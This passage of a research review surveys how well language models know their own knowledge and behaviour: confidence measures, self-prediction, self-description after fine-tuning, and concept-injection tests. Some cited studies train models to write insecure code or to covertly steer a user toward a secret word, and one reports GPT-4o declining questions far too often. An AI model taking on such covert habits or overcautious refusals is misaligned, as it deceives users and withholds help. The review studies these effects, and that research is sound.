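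Its claims match its results on 70 of the 100 questions, but this figure can mislead. A model that got 90 questions right and always said "I know" would match on 90 without distinguishing any question from any other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from a general leaning towards "yes", offers a better measure:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example, d′ = 0.97 − 0 = 0.97. If the model output "I know" equally often whether it was right or wrong, d′ would be 0.

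For graded confidence, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The yes-or-no claims in the example give 0.67.

A model can be calibrated without being sensitive. If the model in the example gave 60% confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. If it gave 99% on every correct answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 but its calibration would be very poor. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) adds that sensitivity depends heavily on how well a model does the task itself. Psychologists therefore also compute meta-d′, which measures the sensitivity of confidence ratings in the same units as the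 task's d′, and divide it by that d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings used all the information behind the answers.

Sensitivity is useful for choosing which questions a model should answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much information each model's confidence carried about its correctness, and how much its accuracy rose if it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.80), but their final accuracy still depended mainly on their initial accuracy.

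### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

None of these measures shows where the model's information comes from. Suppose that 70 of the 100 questions look easy and 30 look hard, and that the model gets 50 of the easy-looking ones and 10 of the hard-looking ones right. An outsider who predicts success on every easy-looking question will produce the table above, with the same d′ of 0.97 and 71%. The model has no advantage over the outsider, so its scores are not evidence of privileged access. It may have used its own internal states, or it may have relied, like the outsider, on how hard the questions look.

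Good calibration can arise in the same way. If the outsider assigns a 71% chance of a correct answer to each question that looks easy and 33% to each that looks hard, both figures will match the model's accuracy exactly. The outsider needs only a sense of which questions are hard and a record of the model's past results.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher can give the same questions to another model of similar ability and look at those that only one model gets right. A question's general difficulty is the same for both models, so it can't explain the pattern if each model claims knowledge more often than the other on the questions that it alone gets right. An outsider might still predict this pattern by knowing that one model is strong on sport and the other on film, so a thorough test also includes a third-party predictor trained on each model's past results.

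### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed two measures that later work often uses. They studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any training as chat assistants.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests a model by having it answer a question, then showing it the question with its own answer and asking whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

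P(True) concerns a fact about the world. Whether George Washington was the first US president doesn't depend on who proposed the answer, so another model could judge it equally well. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model itself can answer the question, and the model estimates it without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times at a sampling temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right, they made 20 training examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a small output layer that reads the network's activations at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned it together with the whole model to predict the labels.

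After training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and was well calibrated. It transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for predicting the last word of a passage, where P(IK) was far too low throughout. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

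To test whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but were trained on different text. On 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408.

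They also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but A and B predicted A's results equally well (0.863 each). P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the gap was small, so most of what P(IK) measured was common to both.

### Asking "do you know?" in a separate conversation

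Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement of three commercial models, at 91%, but the lowest d′, at 0.68. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 had a d′ of 0.94 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.95. Gemini answered 93% of the questions correctly, so claiming to know every answer would have given it higher agreement. The published rates imply that it claimed knowledge on about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

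Smaller open models did worse. Park and colleagues improved them with an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. A copy earned one point for answering a question correctly and one for having correctly said beforehand whether it knew the answer. Without the point for correct answers, a copy could get full marks by always saying it didn't know and then answering wrongly.

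The training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, from 0.29 to 1.02. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The share of questions on which the model's choice matched its knowledge rose from 60% to 78%.

To test whether the models were just recognising familiar subjects, Park and colleagues used questions about invented events. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the answers to half of these questions, after which it answered 52% of them correctly with a d′ of 0.20. They then applied the evolution strategy with ordinary trivia only, and d′ on the invented events rose to 0.65. The events could not have appeared in the model's original training data, but it had recently trained on half of the questions, so it could also have scored well by recognising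 those. Such recognition would still be information about itself, but cruder than checking whether it can retrieve an answer. The study's four controls don't include an outside predictor, so they can't establish privileged access.

Predictions that models make before answering can fail on harder material. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks on a scale of 1 to 10 without solving them. They rated the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their own success.

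### Letting the model decline

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models without asking them about themselves, an approach inspired by animal studies. In its Delegate Game, a model first takes a baseline test. In a new conversation, it receives a record of 50 other questions that includes how often a fictional teammate was right. It then receives questions from the baseline test and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in the baseline test.

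Ackerman controlled for features that make a question look hard, such as its topic, length and answer type. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3 (1 would be perfect). Models' decisions about whether to answer were more closely related to how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the answer options in the baseline test, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

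Surface features often predicted the decisions as well as either of these measures, and sometimes they led to poor ones. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. If a model passes on the right questions, the team can score higher than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

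Ackerman also ran a simpler game with no teammate, in which a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. Models' decisions in this game followed general difficulty more closely than their decisions in the Delegate Game did. The confidence that models stated when asked also followed difficulty more closely in most cases. This supports his use of an unfamiliar choice in place of a self-report. In the Delegate Game, a model might also have delegated only because no answer option was probable enough to beat the option to delegate. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

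His difficulty controls mostly estimate how hard a question is for people, but a question can be hard for people and easy for nearly all language models. So a model that had learned which questions are easy for language models could pass this test without information specific to itself.

In his Second Chance Game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. At best, models changed their answers half as often as they should have. He ruled out random choice, deliberately implausible choice and added noise as explanations for these changes on both question sets for only three models, all from OpenAI.

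Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for what inside a model causes it to decline a question. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to decline and told the model it was better to be safe. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. If the new option did not otherwise change its answers, GPT-4o would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, so it declined far too often and not very selectively.

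The probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen answer in the first round predicted these decisions well. When that probability was 77% after correction for calibration, GPT-4o was about as likely to answer as to decline. This confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, which Kumaran and colleagues measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o's confidence on a particular occasion matters more than its average success on the question, but not whether another model could have predicted when it would decline.

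Kumaran and colleagues ran a causal test on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added the difference between the two averages to its activations on new questions. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in the activations controls declining, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. They had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the added vector may partly represent an inclination to decline.

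### Comparing a model with other models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When the predictors saw both the questions and the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always expected success would have done about as well, and these two figures alone are weak evidence for or against privileged access.

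Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on the past results of eight models, including its own. This version predicted Qwen3 8B's success better than a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's results, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The comparison is uneven because the first version learned from eight models' records and the copy from one. Still, adding other models' results improved the model's predictions about itself, which suggests that much of the skill lies in knowing what is hard for language models in general.

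In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of a question, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Over all questions, the probes that read a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. According to the researchers, questions that both models get right or both get wrong could hide a real advantage.

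But any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On such questions, anything in Gemma's activations that predicts Gemma's success also predicts Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions, but they gave no advantage in mathematics.

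The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. Each model has learned somewhat different facts, but the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on its structure, which any model can detect from the question.

The advantage was also small. In a version that added the larger Qwen3 32B, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on trivia questions. Judging from the published figures, the probes reading a model's own activations scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, where 0.5 is chance. The test also puts probes that read another model's activations at a disadvantage. Suppose a probe reads Gemma's activations to predict Llama's success, and has learned that signs of success in Gemma usually mean success in Llama. On questions where exactly one of them is right, signs of success in Gemma instead go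 with failure in Llama, so the probe is misled. The advantage is still evidence of model-specific information, since this can happen only if Gemma's activations reflect Gemma's own success, but it overstates how much Llama's activations reveal about Llama.

Much of the remaining signal came from familiar subjects. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each factual question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. This resembles the recognition of familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

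The model may not use the information these probes detect when it states its confidence or declines a question, so the results don't show self-knowledge under a behavioural definition. Under a definition that requires privileged access, a model would have to be more accurate than a predictor trained on its past results at saying which answers it knows, on questions where similar models differ.

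## Tests of whether a model can predict and describe its own behaviour

Whether a model answers a trivia question correctly depends on the facts as well as the model, so confidence tests have to separate self-knowledge from a sense of which questions are hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about things that depend only on the model's behaviour, such as the first letter of the answer it would give or its attitude to risk. The two main designs are self-prediction, in which a model states a property of the answer it would give to a particular prompt, and self-description, in which researchers train a model on examples of a habit without naming it and then ask the model about itself.

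### One prediction from prompt to score

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-prediction to test whether models have information about themselves that they could not have worked out from their training data. The test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outside model's predictions of that behaviour. Ideally, the outside model would have all of the first model's training data, but that is too much to provide in practice, so it gets a large record of the first model's answers instead.

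One of their test prompts is to name the next animal after "sheep, lion, cow". Suppose that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, answers "horse" at a sampling temperature of 0. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask Llama what the second character of its response to this prompt would be. Llama must reply without writing out any reasoning. It scores a point for "o" and nothing for any other reply, including a refusal. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, then gets the same question and is also scored against Llama's answer. It scores nothing for "i", even if it would itself have answered "pig".

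The question asks for a property of the model's answer because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. Guessing can still work quite well, since "horse", "goat", "dog" and "monkey" all have "o" as their second letter. Binder and colleagues therefore also compared each model with a rule that always gives the most common reply to that type of question.

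The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character, whether a number would be even, whether the answer would start with a vowel, and whether the model would pick the more short-sighted option. They used about 30,000 examples from six kinds of task, including completing sentences from Wikipedia, continuing lists of countries, and choosing between wealth and fairness. They then tested the model on the same properties in six other kinds of task, including lists of animals, sentences from stories, and exam questions. For example, a model might have learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions but had no practice in doing so for animals.

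Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain probably came from refusing fewer questions, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as an error. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the most-common-reply rule on some properties, such as the third word of its answer.

The main result was that Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, generally the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. A difference in general ability can't explain both gaps. A lack of examples doesn't explain them either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples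 in a separate analysis. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated prediction of the second character would be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training examples recorded only the answer at temperature 0, so they contained no such percentages. On lists of animals, self-prediction training still cut Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for a model trained on another model's answers. Llama was not clearly better calibrated on some other properties, such as whether its answer would be among a given set of options.

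### Stored facts and self-simulation

A model might predict itself well because it has memorised facts about its own habits. Binder and colleagues argue against this partly by pointing out that models predicted themselves poorly before training, but the refusals make those low scores hard to interpret. Better evidence comes from their experiment in which they changed a model's behaviour after teaching it to predict itself.

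The researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked for a prediction. The extra training changed GPT-4o's answers to many prompts it had not seen, and on those prompts its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had been relying on a memorised list of its habits, its predictions would still have matched the old answers more often. The result also held after the researchers rebalanced the test items to account for the possibility that GPT-4o had merely become more predictable. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. However, models lost the ability to predict their new answers when the researchers used many more of Claude's answers.

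Self-simulation explains these findings better. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and a question about the second character of its completion, a model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. Because it would use the same weights that produce its ordinary answers, its predictions would change with them. It would also have access to its probabilities for other completions, which could explain the good calibration. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models for this mechanism.

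The failures are also consistent with this explanation. Models did no better than always guessing the most common reply when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a reply. A model would have to generate many tokens to find these out, and it can't do that while computing a single token. Most models also failed to predict whether their answer to an exam question would be correct, which depends on the facts as well as on what they would say.

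Self-simulation also affects how to interpret the gap between a model's accuracy in predicting itself and its accuracy in predicting another model. GPT-4o may predict Llama partly by simulating its own answer and assuming that Llama's would be similar. Suppose two models can each simulate themselves perfectly and give the same second character on 60% of prompts. Each would score 100% on itself and, if training on the other's answers taught it nothing, 60% on the other. The 40-point gap would measure how often their answers differ. It would show that predictions depend on a model's own weights, but not that the model monitors anything while it computes an answer.

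Such predictions are still self-knowledge, but Binder and colleagues acknowledge that they have little practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can run the prompt. Predictions about faults would be more useful, but the advantage models had in predicting themselves disappeared there. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so both models could predict the fault to some extent.

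The training did not improve self-knowledge in general either. On a benchmark of models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o with self-prediction training scored about the same as a control version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction. It scored higher only on a task that closely resembles the training, in which models predict their own next tokens (0.41, compared with 0.26 for the control).

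### Predictions without special training

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the models Binder and colleagues compared differed in many ways, so we should expect any model to resemble itself more than it resembles the others. They also asked whether models have privileged access without training in self-prediction. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

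Their main experiment concerned grammar. Take the sentences "The cats sleep" (S₁) and "The cats sleeps" (S₂). A model assigns a probability to each, which gives a direct measure of its preference:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies, and measured its stated preference:

ΔMeta = log P("1") − log P("2")

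The model's stated preferences were averaged over both orders of the sentences, so that a habit of replying "1" would cancel out. If a model uses its own probabilities when it judges a sentence, its stated preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of a very similar model.

The models judged grammar well by either measure, so they understood the task. But across the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed somewhat, the two measures never correlated above 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of its close relatives, and only about 0.03 better than they matched those of unrelated models. That difference could come from similarity alone. Once the researchers controlled for how alike two models' direct preferences were, models matched themselves slightly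 less well than expected.

A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct continuation that could have led all the models to agree.

The comparison between near-identical versions of a model is the strictest, but it can reveal little because their direct preferences were so alike that a version reporting its own perfectly would also have matched the other's almost perfectly. The comparisons between less similar models are more informative, and they showed no advantage for a model reporting on itself either. Song and colleagues note that larger commercial models might do better.

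The grammar result is compatible with the self-prediction experiments, in which models not trained for the task also did badly. In the self-prediction task, a model can predict the second character of its answer by starting to answer, but it has no answer to simulate when asked to compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. It would have to recover those probabilities, compare them and use the comparison in its reply, and ordinary training does not obviously teach this.

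*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results for models without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In the first three, a model predicts a particular word of its answer to a creative-writing prompt, predicts how it will judge an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, or identifies which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

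The dilemma task is the most interesting because the model has to predict the outcome of a long piece of reasoning that it has not yet done. The researchers kept 196 dilemmas on which three other models disagreed. For each one they measured p, the probabilities a model gave to the two actions after reasoning; p′, its prediction of those probabilities; and p*, the probabilities it gave when it answered immediately. They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

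KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 0.4 when it answers immediately and 0.8 after reasoning, and it predicts that its reasoned probability will be 0.7. The divergence from the reasoned judgement is about 0.03 for the prediction and about 0.33 for the immediate answer. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned judgements than immediate answers were.

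This could happen without self-knowledge if the request for a prediction makes the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence for this in Qwen3 32B, where attention in one late layer spread more evenly over the text when the model had to predict its judgement. Copying that attention pattern into the run where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the answer. They conjecture that the wider spread lets the model analyse the dilemma more broadly. If so, the model improves its prediction by thinking about the dilemma, and another model might do the same.

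Averaged over the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the published table of scores makes the size of this advantage uncertain. One row, labelled "Self Introspection" but not explained, averages 64.2%, below five of the ten named models. If that row shows how well models predicted themselves and the named rows show how well each predicted the others, models had an advantage on the word and dilemma tasks but a disadvantage on the other two. The clue game left little room for an advantage because every model scored above 90%.

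Naphade and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to answer 500 questions with one of 50 arbitrary labels as its first or second word. When they then asked the model to predict that word, it gave the trained label more often than before training, although no training example had asked for a prediction. They conclude that models can learn to introspect without explicit training. But a simple association between question and label could explain the result. The model may have learned to produce the label whenever it sees the question, even inside a request for a prediction, and the researchers had limited its possible replies to the 50 labels.

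### Describing a habit that nobody named

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models about their general tendencies, whereas self-prediction concerns one answer at a time. They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit that never described the habit, then asked the models about themselves in new conversations that contained no examples.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reused three of their settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, the model learns to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a guaranteed smaller one. In another, it learns to write code with security flaws. The third is a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it or letting the user work out what it is.

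The questions come in several forms. After training on risky choices, the model might have to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety, or rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. After training on flawed code, it might have to say whether the code it writes is secure. After the word game, it might have to pick the word it wants the user to say from a list of ten, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time. Varying the form helps to rule out that a model just favours one reply whatever the question.

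According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley's models could report their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Models trained to take risks gave different reports from models trained to avoid them, which a fixed preference for the word "risk" could not explain.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that such a model can't be repeating a description of itself from its training data. The researchers had only just trained it to take risks, so no earlier text could say that this version of the model does so. They leave open whether the model has some access to its tendency or whether training it to take risks also trained it to call itself risk-seeking.

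An accurate self-description of this kind would still fail the definition that Binder and colleagues use, because it need not depend on anything that only the model can know. Anyone who read the training examples would notice that the choices were risky, and a stronger model given those examples could report the habit just as well. A model that describes itself this way is doing what Binder and colleagues call out-of-context reasoning, which is drawing a conclusion from training examples that are not in the prompt.

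In the grammar study, Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for why models trained on flawed code describe their code as insecure. Ordinary training data may already link unsafe code to statements about producing dangerous code. Fine-tuning on such code could then make both the code and those statements more likely. The same might apply to risk, since people who describe gambles they have taken often say they like risk.

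### Reporting the weight given to each reason

Plunkett and colleagues designed a version of the test in which such associations should be much less helpful. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a name from fiction or myth and one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five features, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. A decision-maker chose the option o with the higher total:

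score(o) = Σᵢ ωᵢoᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of feature i and oᵢ is its value for that option on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor space a weight of −40, leaving aside the other three features. A condo with 0.2 for height and 0.9 for space scores 16 − 36 = −20. Another with 0.7 for height and 0.5 for space scores 56 − 20 = 36, so Macbeth chooses it. Because the weights were random, he was as likely to dislike space as to like it, and nothing about housing in a model's training data would reveal his preference.

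The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used these to estimate the model's weights. The estimated weights correlated closely with the intended ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini). In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each feature, without giving the choice.

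The weights that the trained models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not seen the choices. Those models' reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos and refrigerators explains very little of the result.

Self-simulation can't easily explain the reports either. Internally simulating a single choice would show which condo the model would pick, but not how much each of the five features contributed to that choice, which the reports describe.

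But the models may have learned about Macbeth rather than about themselves. The examples addressed the model as "you", but they also named the character and showed 50 of his choices. A model could infer Macbeth's values from these choices, as it might for anyone else, and then report them. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning may simply have trained the models to report the weights as a side effect. The study also had no third-party predictor that saw the same choices, so the result shows accurate self-report but not privileged access.

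The researchers then trained each model on the true weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose considerably, to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting the weights behind their own decisions is 0.80. These correlations are higher than the shoppers' explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study would suggest, although here the experimenters told the models which five features to consider.

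The benefit extended to decisions that the researchers had not trained. They asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, so the models relied on the preferences they already attributed to those characters. Training on reports about the original 100 characters raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Common sense could play a larger part here, because these weights were not random. Another model might also guess GPT-4o's weights fairly well, but the experiment did not test this.

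### How small a change is enough

Fine-tuning can alter billions of weights, which makes it hard to see how a habit becomes a self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce both. They used adapters, small sets of added weights that researchers train while leaving the original network as it was. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, an adapter of rank 1 changes the output to

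h = Wx + α(a·x)b

where a and b are trained vectors and α is a fixed scale. The adapter can only add the vector b, in an amount that depends on the input. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it has 14,000 trainable numbers, whereas W has 40 million.

The researchers placed an adapter in a single layer and compared it with a much larger one spread over every layer. They then removed the adapter and tried to get the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. For one steering vector, they used the main direction in which the adapter had changed the activations. They trained another directly to make the example responses more probable. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained habit correctly.

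| Change to the model | Risky choices | Flawed code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector taken from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The small adapter did about as well as the large one except in the word game, and a single vector reproduced most of its effect. The small adapter's scores may be slightly inflated because the researchers report results from the best layer for each setting. They also give no scores for the models before training, so it is unclear how often an unmodified model would have said that it prefers risk or writes flawed code.

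These results make a general shift in the model's answers a serious alternative to self-inspection as an explanation for its accurate self-descriptions. If a single vector pushes the model towards risk wherever risk is relevant, the model will be more likely both to choose risky gambles and to answer "risk" when asked about its preferences. The self-description would then be true because one change caused both the habit and the report, without the model having examined its choices. This could still count as introspection on Comsa and Shanahan's lightweight account, since an internal state causes an accurate report of a tendency, but it would not meet a definition that requires the model to represent its own state.

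One test for such a shift is to ask the trained model about somebody else. If it also describes an unknown neighbour or another chatbot as fond of risk, the vector has probably changed the model's answers about risk in general. If it describes only itself that way, the shift is at least tied to the model's use of "I" and "you".

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether every self-description relies on the same direction in the network. They trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on risky choices and one on flawed code. The resulting vectors were close to perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Adding a risk vector led the model to describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, and adding a code vector led it to describe itself as risk-seeking in about 10%. The vectors therefore don't just make a model report any fault it is asked about.

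The researchers conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each domain, and suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" rather than a unified sense of self. The measurements support a narrower claim, because a vector for risk and a vector for flawed code would differ even if the network had one general mechanism for turning its tendencies into self-descriptions, since the tendencies themselves differ. Such a mechanism would lie in the original weights, which neither the adapters nor the vectors changed.

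## Tests that alter a model's internal states and ask whether it notices

In concept injection, researchers add a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations while it runs, then ask whether the model notices anything. This is more precise than training a habit into a model, which changes its weights and may also teach it to describe the habit. The conversation's text stays the same, and the researchers know exactly what they added and where. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and later studies reuse much of his procedure.

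### One injection, from vector to score

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(w) over other words w

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. Researchers can also compute a vector from contrasting texts. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the vector for betrayal is the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts.

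During the test, software adds the vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector already present at a token and α is the injection strength. A weak injection usually has no visible effect. A very strong one makes the model talk about the injected concept instead of answering the question, as when Claude Opus 4.1 responded to a "poetry" vector with "I find poetry as a living breath". Lindsey got the best results at strengths of 2 and 4, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

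The model is told that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and does so on some trials. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues throughout the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim detection before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. Without the requirement on order, a model could write the word, notice that it was out of place and infer an injection. Opus 4.1 failed this requirement in one reply, where it denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

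Researchers also run the prompt without an injection to measure how often the model falsely claims to detect one, because a detection rate can only be interpreted by comparison with that false-positive rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect something on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so the 40% rate is not evidence that it noticed the injections.

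### Results from Claude

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models when Lindsey ran the tests, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models he tested claimed to detect one, so a claim of detection was informative.

Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors worked less well. Even when scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, they led the model to claim detection on only 9 of 100 trials, so the length of the added vector doesn't explain the result by itself.

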